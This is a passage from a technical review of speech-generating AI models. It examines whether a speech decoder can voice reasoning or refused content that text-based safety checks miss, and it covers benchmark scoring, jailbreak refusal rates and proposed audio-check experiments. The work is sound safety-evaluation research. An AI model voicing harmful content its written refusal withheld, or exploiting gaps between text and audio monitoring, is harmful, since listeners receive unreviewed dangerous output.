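If developers retrain a Thinker but not its Talker, the Talker receives hidden states unlike those it was trained on. SHANKS probably adds another difference, because its replies follow silent reasoning that the original Talker's training is unlikely to have included.

Preference-training only the Thinker creates the same mismatch. Developers may train it to refuse more reliably and confirm the improvement in its text, while the Talker converts those refusals to speech less accurately.

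Fine-tuning can also change the token embeddings. Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker uses the Thinker's embeddings to identify each word, so changing them alters the part of its input that should be most stable. *Duopra* avoided this by keeping the embeddings fixed during supervised fine-tuning.

Few teams have measured the effect on speech. *Duopra* warns that training the Thinker can make speech less intelligible, and its cosine similarities, given earlier, confirm that the Talker's input changed. Shu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a related case in *DialectS2S*. They adapted OpenS2S, an open voice model, to three Chinese dialects, starting with two passes of supervised fine-tuning. They then compared a third supervised pass with training on new speech targets, which a text-to-speech program created by reading the Thinker's own answers. The table gives character error rates.

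| Training | English | Mandarin | Cantonese | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary passes | 8.68% | 5.25% | 17.10% | 10.15% |
| Another ordinary pass | 11.49% | 6.85% | 19.80% | 11.27% |
| New targets from the Thinker's answers | 5.56% | 3.28% | 9.53% | 6.98% |

Shu and colleagues argue that the Thinker's hidden states kept changing while the speech targets stayed the same, so the two no longer matched in meaning. The results are consistent with this, but they don't show what happens to an unchanged Talker, because the team trained the Thinker and Talker together. The new recordings would also help simply because they contain the kind of sentences the model itself writes. And the third ordinary pass lowered the error rate in the other two dialects, though the test had only 250 questions across all five languages.

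The closest measurement comes from Moshi. Wu and colleagues gave it text-only preference training, which left its speech decoder's weights unchanged. Afterward, speech matched the text less closely in one version and slightly more closely in the other. A mismatch can therefore make speech less accurate, but doesn't always.

*Duopra*'s method of repair needs no new recordings. Its developers run the original and retrained Thinkers over the same text. They then train only the projector that processes the hidden states, to minimize

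$$1 - \cos(u_{\text{new}}, u_{\text{old}}) + \lambda \lVert \phi - \phi_0 \rVert^2$$

$u_{\text{old}}$ is the original projected state, $u_{\text{new}}$ is the one from the retrained Thinker, and the last term keeps the projector's weights $\phi$ close to their original values $\phi_0$. *Duopra* uses this repair after training on tool use, but it could cause a problem after training on refusals. The target for "I can't help with that" would come from a Thinker that had not yet learned to refuse reliably, so the repair could restore some of the earlier tendency to comply in the Talker's input. A small projector probably can't restore much, but developers should test spoken refusals before and after the repair.

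*Thinking-while-speaking* doesn't provide a measurement either. It omits the usual KL penalty from its reinforcement learning, and it assesses fluency by having a language model read the answer text, which would not detect a change in pronunciation.

### A speech decoder with two sources of hidden states

Silent reasoning leaves the user waiting. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this with a model that makes short remarks while it reasons. The Thinker, which starts from Qwen2.5-Omni's weights, reasons in the background. A separate language model with half a billion parameters receives the hidden states of the user's question and the reasoning so far, and writes the remarks, each about one sentence long. A single Talker speaks both the remarks and the final answer.

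At each text position, the Talker's input is

$$u = e + \begin{cases} \phi_{\text{remark}}(h_{\text{remark}}) & \text{while the Thinker is reasoning} \\ \phi_{\text{answer}}(h_{\text{answer}}) & \text{during the final answer} \end{cases}$$

where $e$ is the text embedding, the two $h$ vectors are hidden states from the small model and the Thinker, and each $\phi$ is a learned projection. Information from the reasoning can reach the Talker in both phases. During a remark, it passes through the small model, which has read the reasoning's hidden states. During the final answer, it comes through the Thinker's attention, as in SHANKS.

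The team trained the Thinker, the small model and the Talker together, which should reduce the mismatch that arises when developers retrain only the Thinker. In each training example, the Talker learned to speak either one of the remarks or the final answer, so it trained on hidden states from both sources, paired with speech that left out the rest of the reasoning. This should make it more likely to keep reasoning silent than an unchanged Qwen2.5-Omni Talker.

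The remarks cut the average silence during reasoning from 12.82 seconds to 0.36, although the final answer then had to wait an average of 4.34 seconds for a remark to finish. Accuracy on spoken math problems was 87.6%, compared with 88.5% for a version that reasoned in silence and 74.5% for one that did not reason. Ao and colleagues also compared spoken and written answers to factual questions:

| Version | Spoken accuracy | Written accuracy | Gap |
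|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 34.1% | 36.7% | 2.6 points |
| Silent reasoning | 39.8% | 42.3% | 2.5 points |
| Reasoning with remarks | 39.5% | 42.3% | 2.8 points |

Reasoning barely changed the gap, so it doesn't seem to have made the spoken answers much less accurate. But a response counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so the model would not lose points for also speaking its reasoning.

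The model's speech scored about the same as Qwen2.5-Omni's on automatic quality measures, but these assess how clear and natural a recording sounds, not whether it contains the right words. In 85.3% of comparisons, human raters preferred the model to one that stayed silent while reasoning. They would probably have noticed long passages of spoken reasoning, but could easily have missed a stray word. Neither this paper nor *SHANKS* reports checking the audio for reasoning that was meant to stay silent, and neither gives a word error rate between the speech and the text.

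Such a check would be harder for the think-aloud model, because its remarks are supposed to mention some of the reasoning. Finding a word from the reasoning in a recording would not show a leak, so a tester would have to compare each recording with the text of the remark and the answer.

The remarks also need separate approval, even if the Talker reads them perfectly. In one illustrative example, a user says the shore is 64 seconds away, and the Thinker interprets this as 64 feet. The model says so aloud, and the user has to correct it. A filter or preference loss that covers only the final answer would miss this remark. The software also adds each completed remark to the Thinker's context to keep the final answer consistent with it, so an unapproved remark can influence an answer that developers check.

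### Keeping reasoning out of the Talker's input

*Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) generates speech without using the language model's hidden states. One language model reasons in text, a smaller one turns the reasoning into sentences suitable for speech, and a text-to-speech program receives only those sentences. Reasoning can still reach the listener if the smaller model includes it, but a text filter can check every word before it is spoken.

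For models that do pass on hidden states, a tester could measure leaks and the effect of retraining in one experiment. The tester would keep the question and answer fixed and run both the original and the retrained Thinker, each with and without a passage of reasoning that contains an unusual word. The Talker would receive only the answer's tokens and hidden states. If the error rate rose with the retrained Thinker even without reasoning, the mismatch would be the likely cause. If the unusual word appeared in the audio only when the reasoning contained it, the Talker would have spoken something that the software had removed from the text.

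## What has been measured: spoken answers against written ones

Developers have mostly tested their own models, with different questions and different ways of counting errors, so their figures are hard to compare. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on the same spoken questions, including dangerous ones, and compared each model's speech with its own text. Several other benchmarks also put dangerous requests to voice models but score the text of the answers.

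### Text-speech consistency on dangerous requests

VoiceAssistant-Eval has 10,497 items in 13 categories. The models are 21 open ones and OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio. A text model, gpt-oss-20b, judges what each model wrote. On the safety task, an answer passes if it clearly refuses or steers the conversation away from harm. The judge agreed with people on 98.9% of a sample of these answers. An automatic predictor rates how natural the speech sounds. Whisper then transcribes the speech, and the software compares the transcript $s$ with the model's text $t$:

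$$\text{consistency} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(t, s)}{\max(|t|, |s|)}\right)$$

$\text{Lev}(t, s)$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and $|t|$ and $|s|$ are their lengths. The software ignores spaces and capital letters. These are the results on the safety task, in order of consistency:

| Model | Written answers that pass | Sound quality | Consistency | Headline safety score |
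|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 83.9 | 86 | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 94.1 | 80 | 99.0 | 74.5 |
| Freeze-Omni | 92.3 | 88 | 98.2 | 79.8 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 (7B) | 49.8 | 90 | 97.4 | 43.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 20.9 | 80 | 95.7 | 16.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 91.4 | 52 | 93.5 | 44.4 |
| Mini-Omni | 55.1 | 66 | 84.4 | 30.7 |
| Moshi with image input | 58.6 | 56 | 83.8 | 27.5 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 62.4 | 88 | 81.3 | 44.6 |
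| Moshi, female voice | 47.5 | 52 | 71.9 | 17.8 |
| Moshi, male voice | 56.1 | 62 | 68.1 | 23.7 |

The headline score is the product of the other three, so it is not a refusal rate. For Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.839 × 0.86 × 0.996 gives 0.719. Roughly half of Moshi's written answers to dangerous requests passed, but its headline scores were only 17.8 to 27.5 out of 100. The multiplication also changes the ranking. Kimi-Audio passed far more often than Mini-Omni2 but got almost the same headline score because its voice sounded worse. GPT-4o-Audio ranks below Freeze-Omni for the same reason.

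The written answers fit the earlier concern that further training can weaken a text model's refusals. Freeze-Omni, which leaves its text model unchanged, did much better than either LLaMA-Omni model. The comparison is rough because the three systems start from different text models.

Qwen2.5-Omni, Freeze-Omni, LLaMA-Omni and GPT-4o-Audio all had their highest consistency on the safety task, and Mini-Omni and Moshi scored within their usual range. If dangerous requests often made speech decoders say things the text had refused to say, consistency should be lower on this task than on others, so these scores are mild evidence against frequent leaks. They could still hide a small number of leaks, because refusals tend to be short and use common words, which makes them easy to pronounce and transcribe.

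Moshi's low scores need another explanation. Wu and colleagues measured a word error rate of about 6% for Moshi, which is hard to reconcile with a mismatch of 28% or more here. With the female voice, consistency was low on every task, ranging from 61.9 to 72.1, so the cause is probably something general, such as recordings that ended before the text did. The discrepancy is reversed for Freeze-Omni, which had a word error rate of 41.2% in tests by Tao and colleagues. A single figure for a model can therefore reflect the test setup as much as the speech decoder.

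Sound quality does not indicate accuracy either. Step-Audio-2-mini, a later model from StepFun, had the best sound quality on requests for everyday advice, at 90, but scored only 77.9 for consistency on those requests.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a model writes a 320-letter answer containing the advice "Do not mix them", and the Talker drops "not". The transcript is three letters shorter, so consistency is $100 \times (1 - 3/320)$, or about 99.1. The spoken advice is the opposite of the written advice, yet the answer scores only slightly below the average for Qwen2.5-Omni.

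Added speech lowers an answer's consistency score more, but may still barely change the average. If a 100-letter refusal comes with 300 letters of forbidden instructions, 300 of the 400 spoken letters are extra, and consistency falls to 25. Five such answers among 1,000 would lower the average by less than 0.4 points, so an otherwise perfect model would still score 99.6.

Wang, Ren and colleagues score very short answers by a different rule, which they added for multiple-choice questions where a model may output only a letter. If either string has fewer than ten characters and neither has more than ten, the pair counts as a perfect match, whatever the words. "London" spoken as "lender" would score 100, as would "I can't." spoken as "I can." If one string has fewer than ten characters and the other has more than ten, the score is zero, so the measure would detect a long addition to "I can't."

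Harmless differences can also look serious, as with the digits in MiniMind-O's answer about the speed of light. An answer that is cut short scores lower even if every spoken word was right.

Recognizer errors can both raise false alarms and hide real mistakes. Suppose a Talker turns "can't" into "can" in one refusal out of 1,000, and the recognizer mishears a correct "can't" in five out of 1,000. A tester would get about six alarms for every 1,000 recordings, and could identify the one real mistake by listening to all six. But a recognizer also uses context to guess unclear words. After "I'm sorry, but I", it may transcribe a spoken "can" as "can't", and then the tester gets no alarm.

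A perfect result also has limits. Suppose 500 spoken refusals all match their text. The highest true failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

$$(1 - p)^{500} = 0.05$$

which gives about 0.6%. At any higher rate, a run of 500 clean recordings would happen less than 5% of the time. A service that speaks 100,000 refusals a day could therefore have up to 600 failures a day after passing this test. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean recordings. The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only 60%, the limit after 500 clean recordings is about 1%.

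Repeated scoring doesn't solve this. Wang, Ren and colleagues scored a sample of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers ten times, and the safety score had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. They rescored the same answers, so this figure measures how consistent the scoring is. The Talker samples its codec tokens at random, so new recordings of the same text could contain different errors.

### Spoken requests, written answers

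A benchmark described as a test of voice safety may use audio for the question but not the answer. VoiceBench, a widely used 2024 test of voice assistants, includes spoken versions of AdvBench's harmful requests. Qwen Team reports a score of 99.3 for Qwen3-Omni on those requests and lists it under audio-to-text, separately from its tests of speech generation. The version that reasons before answering scored 97.2.

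Qwen2.5-Omni scored 99.2 on the same part of VoiceBench, but 83.9% of its written answers passed VoiceAssistant-Eval's safety task. Neither score involved the speech decoder. VoiceAssistant-Eval uses a different judge and draws on both AdvBench and BeaverTails, another set of harmful prompts. Changing the questions or the judge can therefore affect a safety score by far more than the 0.4 points by which Qwen2.5-Omni falls short of perfect consistency.

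Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, found that only 11 of 38 recent speech models came with a safety evaluation that specified its languages. They built a benchmark called RedVox from volunteers' recordings of harmful requests in five languages. The public version has 3,414 items. In some, a person speaks the harmful part and a short typed question follows. In others, the whole request is typed and the audio contains only silence or noise.

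RedVox uses a text judge, GPT-5.5, with Whisper transcripts of the spoken requests, because judges that take audio input still perform poorly. Qwen3-Omni gave unsafe responses to 3.4% of items and controversial ones to another 7.5%. In a further 1.3%, its response was harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 99.3 on AdvBench, because almost a third of RedVox concerns stereotypes, where people disagree about what counts as acceptable.

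*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same harmful requests as text and as speech. Qwen3-Omni refused 98.0% of the English requests in text and 98.2% in clear speech. A text model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the responses, so the result doesn't show whether Qwen3-Omni's speech matched its text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also compared spoken and typed requests, using two models that answer only in text.

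Among the tests of refusals covered so far, only the work on Moshi by Wu and colleagues judged the content of spoken answers, and it did so from transcripts:

| Test | Model | What the safety judge reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT, run by Kyutai | Moshi | The text stream | 83.05 |
| ALERT and XSTest, run by Wu and colleagues | Moshi after preference training | A transcript of the speech | 77.8 |
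| AdvBench in VoiceBench, run by Qwen Team | Qwen3-Omni | The written answer | 99.3 |
| RedVox, run by Savoldi and colleagues | Qwen3-Omni | The text of the response | 3.4% unsafe |
| VoxSafeBench, run by Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-Omni | The text of the response | 98.2% refused |

Text scores are still useful. Let $R$ be the share of dangerous requests that the Thinker refuses in writing, and $d$ the share of those refusals that become harmful when spoken. If the Talker reads harmful text accurately, the share of requests that get a harmful spoken answer is

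$$(1 - R) + R\,d$$

A text benchmark measures $R$ but not $d$. Qwen3-Omni's $R$ on AdvBench is 0.993, so the written answers contribute 0.7%. If $d$ were 0.6%, the upper limit after 500 clean recordings, the speech decoder would add about as much again, so $d$ matters for a model this reliable in text.

It matters much less when someone is attacking the model. In VoxSafeBench, Qwen3-Omni refused only 44.2% of English spoken requests that used a single-turn jailbreak, so up to 55.8% of the written answers could be harmful. A $d$ of 0.6% would add less than 0.3 percentage points. An accurate Talker makes the problem worse here, because it speaks the harmful text clearly.

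VoxSafeBench also includes requests whose words are harmless but whose sound should change the answer. In one test, a child asks how to use a power drill. When Wang, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult, it was right 90.0% of the time. But its answers to such requests took the child's voice into account in only 0.5% of cases, even with a reminder that the sound might matter. The Thinker evidently had access to information that its written answer didn't use. If the features that reach the Talker also contain that information, the Talker might, for example, use a gentler voice while reading instructions meant for an adult, and a score based on text can't detect this.

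### Holding the text fixed

None of these benchmarks varies what the speech decoder receives while keeping the text the same. Two experiments described earlier come closest. Tao and colleagues changed the task, and Long and colleagues hid parts of the text, but neither team tested refusals.

A tester could extend the swap test proposed for Qwen2.5-Omni to refusals, starting with 300 dangerous requests. These should include some that the Thinker refuses only part of the time, since its hidden states then probably contain more of the compliant answer. For each request, the tester lists marker words from the request itself, such as "bleach", and marker words that appear only in the answer the model should refuse to give, such as "chloramine". Hearing "bleach" in the audio would suggest that the Talker had copied from the question, while "chloramine" would be more serious because it would suggest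 that the Talker had recovered part of the refused answer or supplied it from its own weights.

The tester then runs the Thinker over each request followed by the same refusal, "I can't help with that." The software feeds in these tokens instead of letting the Thinker choose its own, and saves the hidden state at each one. The Talker always receives the same token embeddings and the same neutral prompt. Only the answer's hidden states change:

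| Source of the hidden states | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| The dangerous request | Whether its marker words reach the audio |
| A different dangerous request | Whether the marker words change with the source |
| A harmless request followed by the same refusal | Whether danger matters, or any change of topic |
| The average over many requests | How the Talker reads the refusal without a specific request |
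| The average plus random noise as large as a typical swap | Whether any unfamiliar input causes errors |

The other swaps could also give the Talker inputs it never received in training, so without the noise condition, a tester might mistake errors caused by unfamiliar inputs for a leak. A separate set of unaltered runs, with each request in its usual place in the prompt, would show how often failures occur in ordinary use. In a second round, the tester could keep the answer's states fixed and vary the vectors for the prompt.

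The tester also needs recordings known to contain an error. The Talker could read altered texts, such as "I can help with that" or a refusal with "chloramine" added, and the tester could mix these recordings in with the rest. The share of the altered recordings that the listeners and recognizers catch is their detection rate.

Ten recordings of each of 300 requests make 3,000 per condition. If none contained a marker word and the recordings were independent, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%. But recordings of the same request are likely to be similar. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 3,000 recordings provide about as much information as 1,600 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 0.2%. Adding new requests therefore lowers the limit more than recording the same ones again.

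Comparing ordinary error rates also takes large samples. A tester needs about 2,300 independent recordings in each condition to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 2% from one of 1%. A test that counts marker words needs far fewer hits, because those words should almost never occur by accident. If the marker word appeared in six recordings in one condition and none in another of the same size, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time.

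A spoken refusal lasts about two seconds, so all five conditions come to a little over eight hours of audio. People can listen to every recording instead of only those that a recognizer flags. They should write down what they hear before seeing the text, because expected words are easier to hear. They also shouldn't know which condition a recording comes from. Two recognizers of different kinds could transcribe the same audio, as in the "London" test. The listeners could also rate whether the voice sounds firm, reluctant or mocking.

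If "chloramine" appeared only with hidden states from the bleach request, the Talker would be saying something the text had left out. Developers would then have good reason to stop sending it those states, as Qwen Team appears to have done in Qwen3-Omni. If errors rose in every swapped condition and with noise, the problem would be unfamiliar input, and retraining the Talker on more refusals might fix it. Equal error rates in all conditions would suggest ordinary misreading.

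The words might also stay the same while the tone of voice changed. Approval of the text would then cover the words in these refusals but not how they were spoken. Finding no difference at all would be reassuring about this model with these requests and sampling settings, but it would be weaker evidence about a larger Talker or a retrained Thinker.

For Qwen3-Omni, the tester would vary the features of the user's recording, because the Talker probably no longer receives hidden states for text. The refusal and any typed messages would stay fixed. The tester would use recordings of different requests to check for leaked words, and recordings of the same request in calm and frightened voices to check for changes in tone.

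### Checking the text or checking the audio

Until someone runs such tests, a service can check each answer as it goes out. A text filter can act before the Talker starts, while an audio check has to wait for the Talker to produce the speech. Qwen Team's theoretical speeds for Qwen3-Omni allow a rough comparison. The Thinker writes a ten-token sentence in about 0.13 seconds. If the sentence takes three seconds to say, the system needs about 1.4 seconds to generate the audio, because generation takes 0.47 times as long as the speech lasts. Transcribing the audio takes additional time. With six requests running at once, writing the sentence takes about 0.19 seconds and generating the audio takes about 2 seconds.

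Most of this delay affects only the first sentence. That sentence takes three seconds to play, and the system can generate the next one in 1.4 seconds, which leaves 1.6 seconds to transcribe and check it. A long answer could therefore pass through an audio check with only one noticeable pause, at the start. Moshi, which replies almost at once, doesn't have this spare time.

The two checks miss different failures:

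| Failure | Text filter | Transcript of the audio |
|---|---|---|
| The Thinker writes a harmful answer | Can stop it before the Talker starts | Can stop it once the audio exists |
| The Talker drops "not" | Misses it | Usually finds it, unless the recognizer restores the word |
| The Talker adds words | Misses it | Usually finds it |
| The speech ends before a written warning | Misses it | Finds it by comparison with the text |
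| The tone is mocking, or the voice imitates someone | Misses it | Misses it |

For the reasons given above, an audio check would do better to flag specific changes, such as a missing "not", a different number or drug name, or several added words in a row, than to rely on overall consistency. False alarms limit how strict the check can be. If it wrongly stops 2% of correct sentences, it will interrupt about 18% of ten-sentence answers.

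When the check finds a mismatch, the system can have the Talker read the sentence again, which will often remove random slips. At the 13% rate of clear errors in the "London" test, two independent readings would both be wrong about 2% of the time. A mismatch caused by the hidden states or the user's audio would tend to recur, because those inputs stay the same. Services that log repeated mismatches would therefore collect good candidates for the fixed-text experiment.

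Tone and voice need separate checks. A speaker-verification model, like the one Kyutai used on Moshi, can detect when a voice model starts to sound like the user. No comparably reliable check exists for sarcasm or false warmth, because automatic judgments of how speech sounds often differ from people's, as Chen and colleagues found, so people would still have to listen to a sample.
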